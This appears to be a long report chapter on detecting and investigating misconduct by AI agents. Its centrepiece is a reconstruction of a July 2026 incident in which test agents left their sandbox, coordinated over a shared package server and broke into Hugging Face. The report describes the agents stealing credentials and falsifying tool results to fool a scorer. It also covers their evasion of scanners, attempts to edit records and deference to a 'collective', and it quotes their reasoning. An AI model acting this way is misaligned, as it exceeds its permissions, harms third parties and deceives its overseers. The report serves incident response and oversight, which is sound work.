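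AISI then combined automated scanning with expert reading to review all 122 runs, which NSFOCUS puts at more than 212,000 messages. This was worthwhile because harmful actions occurred in 8% of runs, so even the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about nine real alerts and one false one. The 8% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, however, because AISI had removed safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.

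### Matching the response to the alert

The company can choose how to respond to an alert, including whether to notify a person or stop the run, by weighing how likely the alert is to be right, how much harm could follow and how much trouble a false alarm would cause.

| Response | Suitable for | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | One weak sign, such as an unfamiliar host | Almost nothing |
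| Queue it for review | Several weak signs, or a CUSUM alert | A reviewer's 15 minutes |
| Refuse the action and tell the agent why | An action that is hard to undo and that no permission covers | Usually one retry |
| Pause the run until a person decides | Repeated refusals, or a large payment to a new payee | A delay |
| Stop the run and cancel its credentials | Use of a stolen key, or an attempt to alter the logs | The run's work so far |

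Suppose a false stop wastes $20 of work and a harmful run that continues costs $5,000. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 20/(20 + 5,000), or about 0.4%. Of the alerts from the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, 0.9% are real, so the company could reasonably stop those runs automatically, even though its reviewers couldn't keep up if every alert went to a person. If each false stop cost $200, the break-even chance would be nearly 4%, and automatic stops would no longer be worthwhile.

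Refusing a single action is often even less disruptive. In Claude Code, the agent learns why the reviewer blocked an action and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, the software hands control back to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

To stop a run, the company also has to find any sub-agents, rented machines and scheduled programs that may continue after the main program ends. It can trace them through the run's credentials and parent numbers. It should copy the machine's logs before deleting anything. If other runs share the same account or task, it may have to stop those too, as AISI did. The company also needs to set a deadline for someone to review each serious alert. The next section covers the alerts that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion.

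### Testing for missed cases

Alerts do not show how many harmful runs the detectors missed. The company can estimate this by planting known examples of misconduct among normal runs and counting how many raise an alert. One test run could use the decoy key, another could send a dummy client file to an address the company controls, and a third could split a payment between several agents.

The events must not do real damage, and the reviewers should not know when to expect them. Anthropic's experiment met both conditions because the vendor changed only the text that the testers saw and never ran the dangerous command. The company should record separately whether the software raised an alert, whether a reviewer recognised the problem, and how long each step took. If the software catches 90% of the events and tired reviewers dismiss half of those alerts, the company stops only 45%.

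A handful of tests is not enough to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the system catches nine of ten planted events, its true detection rate could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%. The company should also report the result for each type of event, because the system can have a high average and still miss every event of one type.

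Some of the events should stay secret from the people who improve the detectors. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's reviewer, it shared one set of artificial attacks and withheld another. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the new version caught about half of the withheld attacks previously missed, but missed about 2% of those previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Without the withheld set, nobody could have told whether the reviewer had improved in general or only on the attacks Apollo had shared.

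Planted events cover only the kinds of misconduct that somebody thought to plant. As a second check, a company can compare its alerts with reports from other sources. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. That is encouraging, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice. A company should therefore also have people read a few randomly chosen unflagged runs each week. Such a small sample will usually miss rare harm, but it can reveal a common problem that nobody has written a rule or planted a test for.

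## Reconstructing an incident: the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

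Three investigations reconstructed the events. Hugging Face, the victim, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and later a longer timeline. OpenAI's technical report covers the warnings and the response inside the company. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

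| Investigator | Main evidence | Well placed to establish | Poorly placed to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs from a sandbox the agents had used; its own platform logs | Which commands the agents sent, and what its servers did | Whose agents they were, and how many |
| OpenAI | Its security alerts and run records; files the agents had stored elsewhere | Which runs and models took part; what staff had noticed earlier | Damage inside Hugging Face |
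| METR | Messages and transcripts that OpenAI supplied | How the agents divided the work; what they wrote in their reasoning | Whether OpenAI responded well |

### Three warnings before the intrusion

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. It put the note in Artifactory, a shared service OpenAI's agents use to download software packages. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, until the notes amounted to a message board. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it.

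On 27 June, a security tool reported a port sweep (a search for machines that accept connections). Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

The agents' heavy traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. OpenAI started a rebuilt service on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

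The table adds the two signals that came after the intrusion.

| Date | Signal | On its own | Combined with earlier records |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent uses a message board; agents reach the internet | Some agents are working around their limits | Web logs from that day also show agents using other people's Hugging Face credentials |
| 27 June | A port sweep | One evaluation is exploring the internal network | The message board is over six weeks old, so agents in one run can use what another run discovers |
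| 4–5 July | An outage, then an unauthorised administrator account | Somebody has taken over one service | ExploitGym agents were using that service to reach other machines a week earlier |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by unknown AI agents | Somebody's agents attacked another company | OpenAI's agents had repeatedly left their sandbox, and some had used Hugging Face accounts in May |
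| 19 July | Unusual activity by Artifactory's cloud accounts | An evaluation has gained too much access inside OpenAI | Files that agents had stored outside OpenAI contain Hugging Face credentials |

On its own, the administrator account looked like the result of a flaw in one product, so OpenAI repaired that product. Together with the findings of May and June, the account was evidence that agents in separate runs were finding ways out and sharing them with one another, which repairing one flaw was unlikely to stop. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that evening. To address the whole pattern, OpenAI would have had to keep ExploitGym off until someone closed the channels between runs.

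The staff who could have ordered this apparently lacked the information. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board or its significance on 5 and 6 July, although responders had found it eight days earlier. All three warnings involved Artifactory, so connecting them did not require sophisticated link analysis. Searching earlier incident notes for that name might have been enough, if the May team had written a note.

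The sequence looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. None of the three warnings suggested an attack on Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI doesn't report how many other alerts its staff handled in those weeks, or why the on-call staff let the June run continue. They may have thought a port sweep was part of the test, since ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after expanding its monitoring in response to the incident, and it gives no false-alarm rate. An earlier alert might have changed nothing, since staff had investigated the 27 June alert and let the run continue.

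A new rule may therefore matter more, which is that teams receiving one of the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The responders in June had confirmed that their alert was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the run if OpenAI had classed a port sweep as that serious.

### How the two companies found they had the same case

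Hugging Face detected the intrusion from several signals together, using a system in which an AI model sorts through security data. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and published its disclosure on 16 July, without knowing which model was behind the attack. According to its report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July. For about three days, the two companies were in touch and each held part of the evidence.

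OpenAI's security tool raised its next alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It contained nothing that linked it to Hugging Face. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, an agent read 956 secrets from OpenAI's internal store of passwords and keys.

An earlier ExploitGym run had used a file on a public storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Responders then traced the file to a single account there, where agents had been keeping tools and stolen data. They preserved the account's contents and found Hugging Face credentials among them. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials, and the two companies found three matches.

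The first was that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. This was suggestive but not conclusive, because Hugging Face had also begun replacing credentials as a precaution and might have replaced some that had leaked in an unrelated way. If it had replaced half of the credentials in question, two chosen at random would both have been replaced a quarter of the time. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had seen the attacker take these two, which makes the match stronger. Even so, OpenAI concluded at this point only that the incidents might be the same.

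Hugging Face then reported that the Organization 1 account appeared in its own investigation. Few unrelated intruders would use the same account on the same platform. But the account's login details were already public when the agents found them, so two intruders could have used it independently.

The strongest match was the host name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which Hugging Face had also found. An unrelated attacker would have little reason to use the name of a server inside OpenAI's research environment. The host name also identified a company, which the credentials and the account could not do. Hugging Face's credentials were in files that OpenAI's agents had stored, and an attacker planting the host name to shift the blame would not explain how they got there.

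METR later found in the transcripts that agents had noticed their Hugging Face credentials stop working on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it cut them off. Finding the defender's action in the suspected attacker's records is good evidence that both sets of records describe the same event.

The companies could perhaps have made the connection sooner. Hugging Face's disclosure didn't include any host names or accounts that other companies could search for in their logs. Publishing them might have warned the attacker, but Hugging Face could have shared them privately with any company that asked about the incident. Companies can also check whether they hold the same long random credentials by exchanging hashes, without revealing the credentials. If OpenAI had received the host name on 17 July, it might have stopped ExploitGym before the agents broke further into OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

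### Rebuilding 17,600 actions from two sets of logs

Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events. Its later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), gives a total of about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

Hugging Face compiled this list from its own server records and the agents' logs, which it recovered from a code sandbox the agents had used as a base. It mapped the log entries to commands and to submissions to the evaluation hosted in the sandbox, then matched them to the server records. The agents had encrypted many of the programs and messages they sent, and the company used AI models to decipher most of them.

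Each set of logs fills a gap in the other. If the sandbox log shows a request for a private file, only Hugging Face's server logs can show whether the servers sent it. Those servers may receive thousands of similar requests from ordinary users, and the sandbox log shows which ones came from the agents.

The sandbox logs also cover the preparations. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals.

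| Date | Actions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

More than a quarter of the actions happened in the first two days. OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers to 04:38 on 11 July, so the platform's own logs probably contained few of those early actions.

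Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days and sent no stolen credentials outside the company's systems. It gives no error rate for the model's work, which included separating real damage from decoy activity.

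The total of 17,600 covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true number is probably higher. The company found no bulk extraction from its databases in the records it examined, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this does not mean nothing left the environment. The first disclosure reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI's report, published almost six weeks later, adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories.

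The attackers were also hard to count from Hugging Face's records, because many agents worked through the same few outside machines and accounts. Hugging Face described what it saw as one "autonomous agent framework". Counting the agents required examining their own messages and transcripts.

### Estimating how much of the record survived

METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August. The storage area used as the main message board held about 20 million entries. METR worked directly with only the roughly 1.2 million that had the prefix agents put on their messages. An OpenAI researcher helped the team examine the rest, which did not look like intentional messages. Most of the 1.2 million were fragments of files. After joining the fragments, the team had just over 70,000 messages and files, so counting the 1.2 million entries would have overstated the traffic about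 17 times.

The team also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They concluded from the transcripts and the messages that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The team took time to work out which agent was which, because the agents chose their own names. During the first two visits, the team thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage in a joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, and that a later agent with a similar name had taken over its work and then directed hundreds of others.

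The 1,300 transcripts were a much better basis for these conclusions than the first set. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for known steps of the intrusion. To test whether anything was missing, the METR team picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of them to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for agents that the search had overlooked, OpenAI estimated that the first set held roughly 30% of the activity.

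OpenAI then used a simpler selection rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main board. The team drew another 100 messages.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent, but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the first figure could plausibly range from about 95% to nearly 100%, and the second from 86% to 97%. Most of the missing actions happened in periods the transcripts don't cover, either because the transcript ended early or a machine had reset and lost its recent history. A separate estimate based on the resets put that loss at 3–4%, which is consistent with the sample.

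The test measures coverage of the main board only. Agents also exchanged messages elsewhere, and an agent that joined the attack without using the main board would be missing from both the sample and the transcripts. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the messages that agents passed through Artifactory. METR's understanding was consistent with that estimate, but the team did not check it carefully.

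### Putting times on the actions

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The METR team looked for steps where an agent saw the real time, such as by checking a machine's clock, and estimated the times of the steps in between. For example, if an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, the estimate for step 120 would be 14:10.

The team tested this by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. However, known times tend to occur close together, so most of the tests were easy. The worst error was about nine hours, and METR expects larger errors near the start and end of transcripts.

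OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The team already had clock readings for ten of them, and those were right to within a few seconds. The other ten times were estimates, which were right to within a few minutes. Ten estimates are too few to rule out occasional large errors. If one estimate in five were badly wrong, a sample of ten would still contain no bad ones about 11% of the time.

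OpenAI's published timeline puts the agents' first command on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 on 11 July, and METR's puts it at around 16:00. The two seem to disagree by seven hours about when the message board began, with OpenAI giving 16:01 on 8 July and METR about 23:00. They probably dated different events, since METR reports that the agent that started the board created test entries about seven hours before it wrote its first message. An investigator who merges two timelines should therefore check which event each time refers to before treating a difference as an error.

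Times accurate to a few minutes are enough to show how the attack grew over a day, but not which of two agents acted first if their actions were seconds apart. To determine that order, an investigator needs evidence that one agent read a message from the other.

### What the falsified transcripts mean

At least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool results that agents had falsified. The true number is probably higher, because the AI reviewer that found the 96 missed others, including some by the agent that had started the message board. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, which the agents ran to mislead the program they believed would score their work.

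The METR team looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none. The team could not rule them out, because a successful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript, but considered them unlikely because it would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate quality as well. Agents also tried to edit or delete earlier records, but the team found no case in which they had succeeded by 13 July.

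The transcripts are still usable. The method the agents developed for falsifying results leaves its preparations in the transcript, where an investigator can search for them. The falsifications changed tool results but not the agents' written reasoning. However, a tool result that matters to the conclusion needs support from a log outside the agent's control, such as Hugging Face's server records. This applies most to results that make an agent look innocent, because those are the ones the agents were learning to fake.

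Agreement among several transcripts is weaker evidence than it appears, because the agents shared their falsification methods on the message board and the same false result could turn up in many runs. Discarding the 96 transcripts would still be a mistake, because most of their entries are genuine and they come from some of the agents an investigator most needs to understand.

The two reports don't quite agree on the extent of the tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI was describing training runs rather than the July evaluations. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the difference.

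### Who decided what the outsiders could see

OpenAI set the period for METR's review at 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May messages and the damage to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The review also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation. The METR team saw only one transcript from before the Artifactory rebuild on 6 July, and the rebuild had erased the earlier messages from the live service.

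The evidence is therefore uneven. Two organisations have examined the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, and Hugging Face's logs independently show many of its effects. OpenAI's account is the only public source for the warnings of May and June and the decision to let the run continue. That part of the account is more believable because it is unflattering to OpenAI, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that it is complete.

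OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and withheld some figures, including the total number of agents in the tests. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. It acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that concern about discouraging future cooperation influenced some of its judgement calls.

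The working arrangement allowed the team to challenge the data. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied the larger set of transcripts after their sampling showed gaps in the first. If the team had not been able to ask for more, they would have had to base their conclusions on less than a third of the activity.

### When AI systems do most of the reading

There were too many transcripts for a team of three to read in full. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years, to read all 1,300. The METR team had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

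These AI analysts made errors that the team did not notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data when it drafted a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a case in which an agent had proposed a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, but the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the third analyst had made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved the change.

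METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. The last case is especially worrying because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The team saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. If OpenAI had allowed another developer's model to read the transcripts, the team could have compared its answers with GPT-5.6 Sol's.

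Such errors weaken the negative findings most. When an AI analyst reports an example of deception, a person can check it by reading the passage, but a report of no examples gives them no passage to check. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool results, and the team found them only on the third visit, when they followed up an earlier search and ran a new one aimed at tampering.

### Using these methods on a smaller incident

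The research company can use most of these methods to investigate the data vendor's complaint about unlicensed downloads, at far lower cost.

1. Copy the records before repairing anything, including the contents of the file-sharing account, and give a hash of the copies to an outside party. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran it. METR therefore could not exclude the possibility that agents had altered it, though it thought this unlikely.
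2. Search earlier incidents for the same accounts, keys and services. This search should include alerts that somebody explained and closed, since the one on 27 June was of that kind.
3. Exchange selectors with the other party on the first day. When the company asks the vendor for details of the disputed downloads, it can send its own outgoing network addresses and a hash of the shared key.
4. Merge the two sets of records, and mark each event as confirmed by both sides or by only one. If the vendor lists a download that the company's firewall never saw, the agent may have used a rented machine, or somebody outside the company may have the key.
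5. Estimate coverage from a list that the company did not compile. It could draw 100 downloads at random from the vendor's log and try to trace each one to a run. If it traces 80, its records probably cover between 71% and 87% of the downloads. It should find out what the other 20 have in common before it reads any more transcripts.
6. Check estimated times against exact ones, and include some from the beginning and end of runs, where METR expected the largest errors.
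7. Test the AI analyst on events that the company already understands. If it misses four of 20 known downloads, the company should not accept its report that a run contained none. A person should read the original records behind any finding that could lead to an accusation.
8. Record the scope of every negative finding. "No further downloads in the firewall logs from 1 to 30 September, which exclude rented machines" is a claim that the vendor can check and the company can later correct.

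## What the record can show about intent

Even after the research company has traced the disputed downloads to run-48213, it may not know why the agent made them. The agent may never have checked which countries the script covered, or it may have noticed the eight unlicensed ones and run the script anyway because that was the quickest way to update the table. Both explanations fit the logs, but they lead to different predictions about what the agent will do the next time a licence restricts what it can use.

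Intent here means the aim that explains an agent's actions and predicts what it would do in other circumstances. The word does not imply that the agent is conscious.

### Working back from actions to aims

In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled how people infer aims. They showed volunteers a figure moving past obstacles towards one of several marked destinations, and asked at various points where it was heading. Their model assumes that the figure usually takes efficient routes. It calculates how likely the observed steps would be for each destination, and combines this with how likely each destination was to begin with:

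P(aim | actions) ∝ P(actions | aim) × P(aim).

If the figure walks around a wall when going straight would have taken it to destination B, B becomes less likely to be its goal. The model's answers closely matched the volunteers'.

The volunteers had only a few destinations to choose from. Without such a list, behaviour alone does not identify a unique goal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that many different goals can make the same behaviour the best choice. In the extreme case, an agent that values every outcome equally can do anything without acting against its goals.

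Agents also make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what an agent wants and how well it pursues it. An agent that leaves a rented machine running may want the machine, or it may want to save money but be careless. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that even a complete description of an agent's behaviour cannot settle such questions. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because some absurd explanations, such as that the agent wants the opposite of everything it achieves and always chooses badly, are about as simple as the sensible one. The observer has to add an assumption from outside the data, for instance that the agent knows how to switch off a machine.

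The research company can make several such assumptions with some confidence. It knows what it asked for and how earlier runs behaved, so it can compare a few plausible aims instead of every conceivable one.

### An agent rents extra computing time

Suppose an agent rents more machines than anyone expected while updating prices. It may be trying to finish the task by any means, or gathering resources for later use. The company gives the second explanation a prior probability of 0.001 and judges the rental ten times more likely if the agent was gathering resources than if it was trying to finish the task. The company then finds that the agent kept the machines after the task ended, which it judges sixty times more likely if the agent was gathering resources.

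The table works this through for 100,000 imaginary runs, with percentages chosen to give those two ratios.

| | Gathering resources | Finishing the task | Share gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Rented extra machines (50% and 5%) | 50 | 4,995 | 1% |
| Also kept them afterwards (90% and 1.5%) | 45 | 75 | 38% |

The rental alone is very weak evidence of intent, because many ordinary runs also rent machines. Even given both observations, the agent was more likely finishing its task and failed to clean up.

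The 38% also depends on two guesses, the share of ordinary agents that leave machines running and the prior. If that share is 9% instead of 1.5%, the result falls to 9%. A share that high is quite possible at this company, whose GPU reconciliation found idle machines, but the company can at least measure it. Nobody has measured the prior, and a prior of 0.0001 would give 6%, while one of 0.01 would give 86%.

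Better evidence comes from situations in which the two aims lead to different actions.

| Situation | If the agent wants to finish the task | If it is gathering resources |
|---|---|---|
| The task no longer needs the machines | It stops renting | It still rents |
| The task has ended | The machines sit idle | They hold files or keys, or run programs |
| Spending limits are generous | It rents roughly what the task needs | It rents as much as the limit allows |
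| Someone tells it to release the machines | It releases them | It delays, or moves the work to another account |

The company can create the first situation itself by rerunning the task 50 times with the finished price table already in the folder and checking whether the agent still rents anything. The result would be less convincing if the agent recognised the test. The company also can't multiply the evidence from all four rows as if they were independent, because carelessness could explain several of them at once.

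### Do agents seek resources for their own ends?

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently capable AI systems will try to acquire resources unless their designers prevent it. More computing time, money or energy helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all have a reason to acquire them.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) formalizes a related idea, proving that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most possible goals keeps more options open. For example, suppose one path leads to a single final outcome and another leads to a choice of three. If the agent's favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the four, the second path is better three times out of four. But the theorem applies to perfect planners and averages over possible goals. Training produces an imperfect planner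 with goals that are far from random, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how often a real agent will hoard computing time.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve the agent's present desires, and allow more choices later. He found no general bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement, and he concluded that the biases at best weakly support predictions of catastrophe. The third bias is close to Turner's result, and spare machines can keep options open, so the disagreement is partly over how much follows from a mild preference.

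Evidence about real agents comes mainly from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents on hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions.

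These findings suggest that task-driven misconduct is much more common than power-seeking, though they do not rule out power-seeking. Even if the 44 cases were a random sample, finding no power-seeking among them would be compatible with a true share of up to 7%. They are not a random sample, because they are cases that somebody noticed and reported, along with cheating in METR's own tests. METR also concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

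The cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training is the closest to a counterexample, but nobody has published whose wallet would have received the proceeds. The company should therefore treat resource gathering for its own sake as unlikely, but still check for it when machines or keys remain after the task ends. It should expect agents to gather resources to complete their tasks, including resources they have no permission to use.

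### What the July agents wanted from Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 left far more evidence of their aims than agents in most incidents do. Each ExploitGym task told them to exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves success. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks usually started looking for a way to cheat, and within hours METR found them sharing a method for calculating the flag for any task.

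The agents didn't simply submit the calculated flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Many therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked and hoped that private data on Hugging Face would contain clues.

To study the agents' motives, METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The model could assign several reasons to each agent.

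| Apparent reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60 of them, and to find solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. These figures are rough because the METR team had no time to check the labels in detail and found the two motives hard to tell apart in many cases.

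Earlier accounts gave a simpler motive. For example, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the agents wanted to steal test solutions. That was a reasonable reading, since 89 of the 100 showed some interest in solutions or earlier attempts. Hugging Face's server logs would have been little help in correcting it, because a download looks the same whether the agent wants answers or clues about the scorer.

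The agents feared a scorer that would check how they got their flags. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. An investigator who knew this but not what the agents believed might think they attacked another company to gather access for its own sake, since they already had what they needed to pass. The attack makes sense as an attempt to pass the test only given the agents' false belief, which was visible mainly in their written reasoning.

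The agents also knew that the attack was out of bounds. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that METR checked for this, they often acknowledged that what they or others were doing was unintended. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent recognised another's uploads as malicious and decided not to take part. Another had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to use it, although it kept using other stolen credentials. A third asked the message board whether it could email a researcher to get access to a dataset. An agent called 38148C vetoed the idea as social engineering, although an agent of the same name had originally found the stolen credentials.

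Task-driven misconduct explains this behaviour better than independent resource gathering does. The agents' largest projects were all attempts to fool or understand the scorer. PHASEONE[big], which coordinated many of them, seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection to the test, although its run may just have been ending. Several agents wrecked their own runs to get information about the scorer, which would be a strange choice for an agent trying to accumulate resources for itself.

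Some of the evidence is harder to interpret. Two-thirds of the agents showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, and on 13 July agents obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory that METR could not connect to any particular use. In the rented-machine example, the company learned most from what the agent kept after its task was over, but the July record lacks that evidence. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped by early on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs. None of them had found a general way past the scorer, so nobody knows what they would have done with their access after finding one.

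### Hiding from the scorer more than from people

Fraud investigators often treat concealment as a sign that someone knew an act was wrong. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, applies the same reasoning to AI and uses the term "consciousness of guilt" for cases where the model writes down less of its reasoning while doing something it should not. Agents do hide things, and 25 of the 44 incidents METR has catalogued involved both overreach and deception.

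The July agents mostly hid from software. They often worked out how to get past automated checks, for example by breaking up a stolen password so that a scanner would not recognise it. At least 20% showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts, and in the cases METR examined, the stated purpose was always to fool the scorer. Reasoning about how to avoid human attention was rare, though METR's AI analysts may have missed some attempts to hide from people. The clearest examples were harmless-sounding labels on malicious files, and one agent that chose a stolen account because the account looked well established. The agents did not disguise their written reasoning.

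Agents seem to hide their actions from whatever they expect to fail or block them. Deliberate concealment is good evidence that an agent expected an objection, but its absence shows little, because an agent can break a rule openly when it doesn't expect anyone to enforce it. Agents that expect a human reviewer may behave differently.

### Copies that think alike and cooperate

Evaluating each run alone relies on the assumption that agents work separately, but agents on the July message board shared tools and stolen credentials with no clear benefit to their own tasks. METR did not notice any agents leaving the general work to others while pursuing their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs. One agent reasoned, "We should obey collective," when a coordinator expected it to sacrifice its chances.

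Copies can also act alike without contact. Two agents invented personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, and METR believes the second did not get the idea from the first. Other agents had also set up a similar board about five hours before the main one, and the agent that founded the main one did not know about it.

Copies of one model may behave alike without coordinating, so the company should not count their runs as independent evidence. Suppose one run in 100 misuses a key. If runs were independent, the chance that five particular runs would all do so would be one in ten billion, and an investigator might conclude that somebody had organised them. But five copies of one model that meet the same obstacle may all misuse the key without any contact, just as they may all open the same web page.

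Treating all copies as one actor would be equally wrong. The July agents overwrote one another's work, argued about who was in charge and sometimes posted under the wrong name. At least 19 of them published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. The copies can't be assumed to act independently, but stopping or blaming all of them for what one did would require evidence about the others.

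### When a run's aim changes

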